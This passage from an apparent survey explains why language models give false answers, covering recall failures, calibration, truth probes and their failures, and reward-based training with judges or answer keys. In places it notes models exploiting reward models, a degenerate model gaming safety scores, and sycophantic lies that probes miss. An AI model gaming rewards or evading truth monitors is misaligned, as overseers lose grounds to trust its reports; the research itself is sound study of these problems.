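| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a model needs to succeed on only one of two tasks for storage but on all four questions for knowledge. The passage may also help a model guess a fact it never learned, though Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that nobody could guess. But the definitions are the same for both groups of pages, so they don't explain why recall is so much worse for the less visited pages.

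Other results also suggest that the problem is recall. Most models did worse on the reverse questions, but not when they could choose from several options, so they could recognise answers that they failed to produce. Thinking let the models designed for it recover 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored.

Changing a name can have a similar effect. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked models the same questions about people and things under different names. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, a name he also records under. In an initial test, 23.7% of pairs of names produced one right answer and one wrong one. Some of the right answers may be lucky guesses, especially for occupations.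 Across 13 models, changes in spelling mattered less than nicknames and abbreviations. How often the corpus mentioned a person under any name helped predict accuracy, even after allowing for the frequency of the name in the question. Models therefore seem to connect what they learn under different names, but only partly.

### Telling the causes apart

Together, these methods can separate three reasons for a false answer:

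| Cause | What further tests would show |
|---|---|
| Popular misconception | The same false answer returns when the question is reworded and in other models, while similar trivia questions cause no trouble |
| Fact never learned | The model cannot complete the passage the fact comes from, and the corpus has few relevant documents |
| Failure of recall | The model completes the passage, picks the right answer from a list, or succeeds with another name or after thinking |

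A wrong answer can have more than one cause. A model might complete a medical article correctly and still tell a casual questioner that cracking knuckles causes arthritis. The model would then have stored the true answer, but the wording of the question would favour the popular one. Thinking may help here too, though the Wikipedia facts can't confirm this because few of them contradict a misconception.

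### What sounds true and what is true

A model could judge most claims correctly by how plausible they sound, since true claims usually sound more plausible than false ones. There is evidence that models use shortcuts like this early in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and asked it, for example, which of two countries is larger. During the first 1,000 training steps, the best predictor of its answers was how often the corpus mentions each country.

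Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models outgrow such shortcuts. They used checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) from two open model families, OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). Each prompt began with obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled "True" or "False". The model then had to judge a claim whose truth and plausibility conflict. One set had 287 surprising truths, including that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The other had 277 claims testing common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles". Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False", and averaged the results over four random selections of the labelled claims.

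The models' scores repeatedly jumped and collapsed between checkpoints, even after trillions of tokens of training. If the models had gradually learned to track the truth, their scores should have risen fairly steadily. Wen and colleagues show these results only as graphs, but they give exact figures for a related arithmetic test. The worked examples in that test had the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next problem rather than continue the count. The larger OLMo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

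Several controls make ordinary noise an unlikely explanation:

- On ten standard tests of sentiment, topic, mathematics and general knowledge, the same models' scores stayed stable.
- The swings remained when the researchers measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers. They therefore don't come from tiny changes that push an answer just over a threshold.
- One further training step on random text left the probabilities almost unchanged, even with a large step size.
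- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings in the arithmetic test but did not remove them.
- All checkpoints came from the general stage of pretraining, with the text in random order, so a planned change in the data can't explain the swings.

The single training step rules out step-to-step jitter, but it doesn't explain what happens over the 20 billion tokens between two checkpoints. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow methods compete for limited space in the model, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. In a small experiment on the arithmetic test, they could steer a model either way by choosing its training text. They did not repeat the experiment with the claims about truth.

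The labelled claims fit two rules equally well, "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true", and the test measures which one the model applies. A model with a low score may therefore still have the facts about Mercury. Scores on different sets of questions within each test were usually only weakly correlated, though more strongly in larger models, so a checkpoint that rejected plausible falsehoods on one set could fail on another.

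### Calibration on exams and elsewhere

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by the probability it gave them and plot the share of correct answers in each group. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" (OpenAI, 2023) includes such a plot for part of MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they matched clearly less well after post-training.

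GPT-4's good calibration before post-training is expected from the training loss. Kalai and colleagues also tie this kind of calibration to errors on rare facts. Post-training optimises for ratings or checked answers, so it doesn't have to preserve calibration, and it can reward confident guessing. But the GPT-4 plots cover one old model on one kind of question, so they are weak evidence of how well current chatbots are calibrated.

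Even perfect calibration on an exam can hide a group of questions on which a model is confidently wrong. Suppose it gives its chosen answer a probability of 90% on each of 1,000 questions:

| Questions | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 855 (95%) |
| About misconceptions | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole exam, but on a test with only the 100 misconceptions, it would be wrong more than half the time while still giving its answers 90% probability.

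The usual explanation for why models are calibrated also doesn't apply to misconceptions. The loss trains a model to match its probabilities to what people write, and on exam subjects people mostly write the correct answer. When most writers repeat a misconception, matching them makes the model confident in the wrong answer.

In a multiple-choice exam, the right answer is among the options and the model only has to recognise it, whereas an open question requires the model to recall it. When answering an open question, a model may spread its probability sensibly over many answers and still state one of them as if it were certain.

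## Whether models represent truth internally

A model that answers a question wrongly may still contain the information needed to answer it correctly, as the experiments with Wikipedia facts showed. Researchers have therefore used probes to test whether true statements produce different activations from false ones.

### How a probe works

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. To build a truth probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" (true) and "Paris is the capital of Australia" (false), and usually record the activations at the last token. A linear probe then computes a score,

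s = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. A statement counts as true if its score is above zero.

Each list of activations is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. True and false statements are linearly separable if a flat surface in this space has all the true ones on one side and all the false ones on the other. The weights w point perpendicular to that surface, from the false side to the true side, and researchers call this the truth direction. A simple way to find it is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. According to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found that this works as well as a trained classifier.

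A probe with thousands of weights can separate a few hundred statements by almost any labels, even random ones, so only its performance on new statements is informative. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 if every true statement scores below every false one.

### A method without truth labels

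People supply the labels for such a probe, so it may learn their labelling habits along with anything the model represents. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no truth labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests it.

The method turns each question into two statements by adding each possible answer: "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word was added. The probe then gives the two statements probabilities of being true, p₊ and p₋, and training minimises

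(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

averaged over all pairs. The left-hand term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalises a probe that avoids the choice by giving both statements 50%.

| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
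| 90% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe that assigns high probability to "Yes" has the same loss as one that assigns high probability to "No", so the method can sort statements into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. Canavan and colleagues choose whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the two groups agrees better with the labels.

Researchers can also introduce labels when they write the pairs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out that its pairs, which contrast a correct completion with an incorrect one, require someone to know the correct answer. Writing a yes/no pair only requires knowing that the two answers contradict each other.

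### Many features satisfy the loss

Truth is only one of many properties that differ between the two statements in a pair. Suppose every prompt also mentions what a character, Alice, thinks the answer is. A probe that assigns 100% probability to Alice's answer and 0% to the other has zero loss, however often she is wrong. The loss is also zero for a probe that assigns 100% to "Yes" and 0% to "No" when the question mentions a city, and the reverse when it doesn't.

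Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023. According to Canavan and colleagues, Farquhar's group showed that the method can easily pick up a character's opinion, or extra words added to the text, instead of the correct answer.

Canavan and colleagues tested whether other methods have the same problem, including some that learn from labels on easier questions. They gave a model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think the character's opinion had a larger effect because it is more prominent in the model's activations.

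They also used comments from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, nearly every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy. In another test, they mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, and the methods assigned about as much confidence to the value judgements as to the mathematics.

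Without labels, a developer using such a method would have no direct way to notice these failures. A truth direction may still exist, but the results show that consistency and confidence are not enough to find it.

### Directions that transfer and change the output

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on labelled statements about one subject and tested them on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published results with those of a classifier given only the statements' wording. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on statements about Spanish words and their English translations, the wording classifier got 49% right, while the probes got 97% right in models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. Since the wording of number comparisons did not help with translations, the probes must have used something more general.

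Those probes had been trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. When trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got 7% right, and the probe for the larger model got 55%. A probe that detects whether the first number is larger would get every training statement right and every test statement wrong. Varying the training statements can rule out only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

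Researchers can also add the truth direction to a model's activations and see whether its output changes. Marks and Tegmark found that it does. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how much more such a change affects the correct word than a random one. They compared four directions across 16 models. The direction defined by the difference between the average activations for true and false statements had the weakest effect, at 0.155 on a standardised scale, and the strongest reached 0.439.

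These interventions show that a direction influences what the model writes, but not that it represents truth, because a direction for "what people usually say" would also make "Canberra" more likely.

### Why training on text could produce a truth direction

Next-token training does not require a model to sort statements into true and false, so a truth direction needs an explanation. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues propose one in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They start from what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that false statements cluster, as in the news articles described earlier. If so, a model can predict a text better by tracking whether the text has been accurate so far.

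To study the idea in isolation, they built a corpus of four-token sequences. Each consists of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, for example:

| Type of sequence | Subject | Attribute | Subject | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Australia's capital | Canberra | Churchill's nationality | British |
| False | Australia's capital | Paris | Churchill's nationality | Peruvian |

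A share ρ of the sequences are true, with both attributes correct. In the rest, both are random picks from the full list.

Consider the prediction of the final token by a model that has memorised every correct attribute. If it ignores the earlier pair, its best probability for "British" is slightly above ρ in every sequence. If it checks the earlier pair, it can tell almost perfectly which type of sequence this is. It can then predict "British" with near certainty in true sequences and spread its probability over all attributes in false ones. As the list of attributes grows, the reduction in loss at the final token approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

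H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

A hidden bit that records whether a sequence is truthful has an entropy of 0.693 nats when half the sequences are true, 0.325 when 90% are, and 0.056 when 99% are. The bit is therefore most useful when true and false sequences are equally common.

### How a small model computes the bit

The simplest model Ravfogel and colleagues analyse has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. A normalisation step then rescales the result to a fixed length.

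During training, the model learns to add the stored attribute and subtract the subject when it processes a subject, so "Australia's capital" adds "Canberra" and subtracts itself. When the model processes the attribute, it subtracts the attribute and adds the subject it belongs to. These contributions cancel if the attribute is "Canberra", but if it is "Paris", traces of both capitals and both countries remain in the activations.

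The leftovers increase the geometric length of the list of activations. In a simple case where every contribution has a weight of 1, the length is √2 after a true pair and √3 after a false one. Normalisation divides by this length, so a component that was 1 in both cases becomes 0.71 after the true pair and 0.58 after the false one. A linear probe can separate these values. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear probe could separate true from false pairs at the attribute token in this model.

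The same rescaling helps prediction by making the model more confident in its stored answer for the next subject after a true pair and less confident after a false one.

### Two phases of learning

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all parts of a one-layer model on a corpus with 99% true sequences, learning happened in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even after a false pair. True and false sequences suddenly became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attributes after a false pair.

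True and false sequences took longer to separate when a larger share of the sequences was true. The separation still appeared when 99.9% were true, but not at 100%. In this setting, training on a corpus with no falsehoods did not reward distinguishing them from truths.

In these experiments, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with a subject in training. If 99% of the training sequences about Australia's capital had named Sydney, the model would have stored "Sydney" and represented "Canberra" as false.

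The false attributes were also random. If they had followed a consistent rule, as Krestnikov's coherent errors did, the hidden bit would only have distinguished two groups of writers, as with Joshi and colleagues' invented authors.

### Checks on larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small standard Transformers on pairs of short English sentences that were either both true or both false. The two phases appeared again. However, each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment can't show whether a single truth direction covers several kinds.

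One experiment with the pretrained model Llama3-8B tested how earlier sentences affect a statement about which language a person speaks. The correct language was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the model's activations in the truth direction made the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. This fits the hypothesis that models represent truth internally, although a model could also learn from false sentences in a prompt that false answers are wanted.

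To see when the ability develops, they examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC for whether the preceding text is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Here the two abilities grew together, without the sudden change seen in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible explanation. The incentive to track accuracy may well apply to large models, even if they compute accuracy differently.

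### Negation and unfamiliar data

A probe that detects truth should classify a statement and its negation oppositely. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2024 that truth probes face basic obstacles, including negation, paraphrase and transfer to new data. A probe trained on statements without "not" may have learned a feature that correlates with truth only in such statements.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that whether truth probes generalize to negated statements depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple positive statements had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance, yet it found that negation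 made no difference to its probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes also work on statements joined by "and" and, less well, by "or". Negation is a serious problem for some probes, but their failures don't show that models lack a truth direction.

Part of the problem may be how the model has to express its answer. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations produced by the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" Its AUROC was 0.815, but fell to 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" They then compared activations for the same proposed answer under different instructions and found a small set of directions along which the activations changed with the instruction. Removing these directions from the probe raised its AUROC on the negated question to 0.802.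 This correction needed no truth labels, but training the probe did.

Probes can fail on unfamiliar data in ways that are harder to explain. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found that changing the style of medical questions did little harm, but moving from one collection of exam questions to another could make a probe fail. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so a more general direction exists, but training on narrower data did not find it.

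### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two possible outputs classifies every statement as true or false, even one about an invented city such as Staakess. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested existing probes on such statements after adding a procedure that let the probes abstain. The probes still often classified the statements confidently as true or false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad question two other common assumptions. Researchers label statements by what people know, but a model may never have learned, for example, that Bissau isn't in Congo. Researchers also usually take activations only from the last token, where the information about truth may not be strongest.

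Their own probe uses every token in a statement and combines three separate classifiers, for "true", "false" and "neither". It transferred to new subjects better than the other probes they tested. By one measure, the directions for "true" and "false" represent 1.93 independent directions out of a possible 2, so they are not exact opposites, as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line.

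The evidence for a separate "neither" signal is less convincing, because all the statements in that class contain made-up names. A classifier could identify these statements by the names' unfamiliar spelling, without using any information about truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that more natural examples are needed. A real but unsettled claim, such as the one about the minimum wage, would be a better test because all its words are familiar.

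### Truth or consensus?

According to Ravfogel and colleagues, the "truth" that earlier probing studies found is consistency with the majority of training examples. Most test statements would get the same label under either criterion. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is both correct and what most people write, so a probe trained on such statements could have learned either property.

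*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this kind of ambiguity in a game where a model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true answer is always the one the game requires, so a probe trained on those trials could be detecting either truth or the required answer. Only rival trials, where the two differ, can show which one the probe detects.

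Changing what a model says is another way to test what a probe detects. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They probed it with claims that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Fine-tuning raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. This suggests that the probe was not simply detecting what the character would say. But modern writers also reject the aether, so a probe that detected present-day consensus would give the same result.

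A decisive test needs claims on which truth and consensus disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that most of the training text repeats the misconception about knuckles:

| Statement | True | Usual in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is the capital of Australia. | No | No |
| Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. | No | Yes |
| Cracking your knuckles is harmless to your joints. | Yes | No |

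Researchers could train a probe on uncontroversial claims like those about Australia and test it on claims like those about knuckles. The truth and consensus labels are exact opposites on the test claims, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and consensus must add up to 1, as Jayabahu shows for his game. For example, an AUROC of 0.8 for truth would mean 0.2 for consensus.

A probing test could start from the surprising truths and misconceptions that Wen and colleagues collected. They measured the model's answers, however, and a probing test would also need to count how often the training text supports each side, which is possible only for models with open corpora. None of the probing studies described here combines such counts with claims on which truth and consensus disagree.

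Even a probe that passed might be detecting what experts write, since doctors contradict the belief about knuckles. An artificial corpus could separate truth from every kind of repeated claim. Suppose it gives correct departure times and journey lengths for trains, but most of the arrival times it states, including those in official timetables, are an hour too late. A representation of consensus would favour these incorrect times. If a probe trained on other facts favoured the arrival times calculated from the departure times and journey lengths, the model would be representing something that follows from its training text but that most direct statements in the text contradict.

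## Training methods that add a judge or an answer key

A model that represents the correct arrival times internally still gets a lower next-token loss by predicting the wrong ones wherever the timetables state them. Developers can change what the model says through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes something, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A low score works as a negative example, which ordinary text rarely provides. Whether this makes the outputs more truthful depends on what the scorer compares them with.

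### Rewards taken from the text itself

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) turns next-token prediction into a reasoning task. The model gets the beginning of a passage, writes out its reasoning, and predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token in that continuation ends, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training favours those that score above the average of the eight.

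For the forum post about Australia, the model gets a reward of 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Canberra". To reason well here, the model would recall that the capital is Canberra and use signs of a careless writer to predict the mistake.

This reward also treats disagreement differently from the ordinary loss. In the example of 70 documents that say A and 30 that say B, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. If a model instead predicts A with probability q and gets a point for each match, its average reward is

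0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The model does best by always giving the majority answer, whether or not it is true.

Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, using only tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. On the hardest tokens in held-out solutions, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.8%. On 200 questions with checkable answers, the model's score rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, while ordinary next-token training on the same text cut it to 10.7%. The form of the reward can therefore matter a lot even when the reference stays the same. But published solutions to competition problems are mostly correct, so these results don't show how well the method works on text that is often wrong.

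Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, point out that the 14-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason from a stronger model, which makes it unclear whether the method helps base models. Their own method gives partial credit. It rewards a piece of reasoning, or "thought", by how much it raises the probability of the token that actually follows:

r = ln p(token | context, thought) − ln p̄(token | context)

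Here p̄ is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't use the thought. If a thought raises the probability of "Sydney" from 5% to 20%, its reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. If a thought names the correct capital and lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 5% to 1%, its reward is −1.61. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy against the data distribution. In a corpus where most writers name Canberra, a thought that names it is therefore rewarded on average, but only because most writers name it too.

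Training a 1.7-billion-parameter base model this way on general text raised its average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training on the same tokens.

Requiring an exact match penalizes good continuations that use different words. In the Tencent paper *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) have the model predict a whole sentence. Another language model then checks whether the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real continuation. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on difficult science questions by 8.1 points. The judge's instructions cover only meaning, so "Australia's capital city is Sydney" would earn full marks for matching the forum post.

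*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) rewards a continuation that produces activations similar to those of the real continuation, and *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts the corpus reward to models that process each token repeatedly. Neither method provides information about whether the corpus text is correct. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) makes the related criticism that raw text has no objective check and usually allows several valid continuations. For example, if a model completes "The last ferry leaves at" with the correct time for one ferry but the writer meant another, the model gets no reward.

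### A language model as the judge

Meta's method, Self-Improving Pretraining, allows the reward to depart from the text. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, start with a strong model that has already been through post-training and use it to help train another. The full method has five steps:

1. Split a document into a prefix and the 128 tokens that follow it, called the suffix.
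2. Have the strong model rewrite the suffix if it is unsafe or of poor quality.
3. Have the model in training write its own continuations of the prefix, called rollouts.
4. Have a judge, which is also a post-trained model, score the candidates. These can include the original suffix, the rewrite and the rollouts.
5. Update the model in training so that the best-scored candidate becomes more likely relative to the worst-scored one.

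Early in training, the judge usually picks the original or rewritten suffix because the model's rollouts are poor. As the model improves, the judge picks its rollouts more often. The prefix is unchanged, so the model is also trained to write good continuations of bad text. A quality filter that removed the whole document would remove those training examples.

In their experiments on factual accuracy, Tan and colleagues used a simpler version without rewrites. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared 16 rollouts, using the original suffix as a reference. It gave each rollout 1 point for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. They also added a score for general quality.

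They applied this to a pretrained Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its average score on five sets of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, a relative gain of 36.2%. Part of the gain could come from the extra training, but ordinary next-token training on the same collection raised the average only to 44.0. The relative gain over that baseline is 30.9%.

GPT-OSS-120B also graded the tests in which models write text, so the trained model may partly have learned to write text that this judge scores highly. On continuations of held-out web text, the score rose from 36.6 to 63.5. The gains were smaller on the two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, which need no judge: from 22.4 to 27.7 on one and from 35.9 to 42.5 on the other. These smaller gains are better evidence that the model became more accurate, although it still did poorly on both versions.

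### When the source text is false

The judge's instructions describe the human continuation as "assumed accurate ground truth". They also allow the judge to use its general knowledge, and they list both sources as grounds for accepting or rejecting a claim. On a false source text, the two grounds conflict:

| Rollout for the forum post | According to the human continuation | According to general knowledge |
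|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | Supported | Definite hallucination |
| "Canberra" | Definite hallucination | Supported |

The instructions make the human continuation the primary reference but include no explicit rule for such a conflict. A capable judge would probably identify Canberra as correct, though it might still mark "Canberra" down for contradicting the text. If the text gives the wrong departure time for a small ferry, the judge is unlikely to have learned the right one and will grade by the text. The method should therefore correct false source text mainly where the judge has learned the right answer and favours it over the text. Obscure errors, and misconceptions the judge has also learned, would survive.

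Even so, Tan and colleagues found a practical reason to use the text as a reference. When they compared judges on 200 web passages, the judges assessed factual accuracy better with the original continuation than without it. After checking some verdicts by hand, the researchers decided that GPT-4o's were the best and used them as reference labels. They chose GPT-OSS-120B partly because it agreed with those labels more than a Llama model did.

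The judge is also instructed not to count odd events in a story as hallucinations if they are plausible or creatively reasonable. This avoids marking a novelist's inventions as errors, but the judge first has to recognise that the text is fiction.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did little better than guessing when it had to judge between the original continuation of a passage and a deliberately spoiled version. It tended to prefer text that felt complete over text that fitted the passage. Further training, again with the original text as the right answer, raised its accuracy above 90%.

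Another run trained a model on its own single rollouts, without a judge. The model began to produce meaningless strings of words and symbols, yet it scored 99.5 on the safety tests, higher than any model trained with a judge. Meaningless strings also contain no false statements, so a reward for avoiding errors has to be combined with some measure of whether the text is worth reading.

### What people and programs can check

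Developers usually add human judgement through preference ratings. People compare two answers to the same question, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Another method uses tasks whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call these verifiable rewards.

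They can reach different kinds of statement:

| Statement | Preference ratings | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 15 = 32 | Raters can check it | A program can calculate it |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Raters know it or can look it up | Somebody has to write the key |
| Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. | Depends on whether raters share the belief | Depends on who wrote the key |
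| Barack Obama is the president of the United States. | Raters judge by today's date | The key goes out of date |
| The last half hour drags. | Raters can compare how useful the reviews are | Nothing to check |
| A high minimum wage does not reduce employment. | Raters may favour their own side | No agreed answer |

Preference ratings can cover almost anything people write, but they are expensive, and Dong and colleagues note that a model can learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit, but few subjects have large collections of questions with checkable answers. Verifiable rewards also leave the reasoning unchecked if the program tests only the final answer.

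Some evidence suggests that preference training makes models more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Adding correct statements in post-training therefore does not reliably make a model more truthful.

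Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers may also help a model answer factual questions. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter base model on demonstrations of reasoning, then with verifiable rewards on mathematics problems. Its MMLU score rose from 50.1% to 58.4%. The demonstrations may account for much of this gain. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so the model may have become better at using facts it already had.

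Rewarding correct answers does not necessarily teach a model when it is likely to be wrong. Tan and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence separated its correct solutions from wrong ones and from attempts at unanswerable questions. After training with a plain reward for correct mathematics answers, the model's confidence separated them less well than before on two of four tests.

It improved on all four when they also had the model review each answer, state its confidence, and receive a reward based on the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is

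0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c²

which is lowest at c = 0.7. The reward thus favours an honest estimate, but it still needs an answer key to establish which answers were correct. The model remained better at accepting its correct solutions than at rejecting its wrong ones.

### When raters or keys are wrong

A mistake shared by most raters can become more common in a model's answers than it is among the raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and 40% prefer the correct one. A standard reward model sets the difference between the two rewards to the logarithm of those odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The language model is then trained for high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier probabilities. In the best solution, the odds of the false answer are the earlier odds multiplied by

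(60/40)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave both answers equal probability, it ends up giving the false one 60% when β is 1, but 98% when β is 0.1. The penalty was meant to keep the model from straying too far, and here a weak penalty turns a modest majority into near certainty. This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real training may not.

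A wrong answer key has a less predictable effect, because it does harm only when it agrees with a mistake the model already makes. Suppose the key lists 22 as the answer to 17 + 15, and the program compares eight attempts with one another, as Dong and colleagues' method does. If all eight attempts give 32, they all score 0, so none beats the average and the question doesn't change the model. If one attempt gives 22, it scores 1 against an average of 1/8, and training makes that answer more likely. A common error in a key is therefore more dangerous than a random misprint. The same applies when the reward comes from raw text that contains a popular misconception.

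### Tests that use the corpus as their key

Developers choose between models by their test scores, so a test's answer key influences training even when its questions never appear in the training data. Some of these keys come from ordinary text. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduces FACTOR, a method that treats a sentence from a document as the factual continuation of the text before it. A language model writes false versions of the sentence, for example by changing the year a judge took office. Other programs filter out versions that don't contradict the original or that read badly.

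The tested model then chooses among the original and three false versions. Its choice is the version to which it assigns the highest average log-probability per token. Averaging prevents sentences from winning merely because they are short.

Muhlgay and colleagues applied this method to Wikipedia, Reuters news and answers written for experts' questions. People checked samples of the false versions and found that about 98% contradicted the originals. This check assumes the originals are true. If Wikipedia has the wrong year and one of the altered versions has the right one, the test penalises a model that ranks the correct version highest.

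GPT-NeoX-20B did best of the models tested, scoring 58% on the Wikipedia test, where guessing would give 25%. Models that predicted text better did not always score higher. OPT-66B predicted Wikipedia less well than the smaller GPT-J-6B but did better on FACTOR, and people who checked text written by both found OPT-66B's more factual. The ordinary loss covers everything in a sentence, including style and punctuation, while FACTOR compares sentences that differ mainly in a fact. If a corpus is mostly right, a developer can therefore use it to learn something about a model's accuracy that the average loss doesn't show.

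### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Even with a correct answer key, a test's scoring can encourage false statements. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, allows partial credit, but on its grading scale "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

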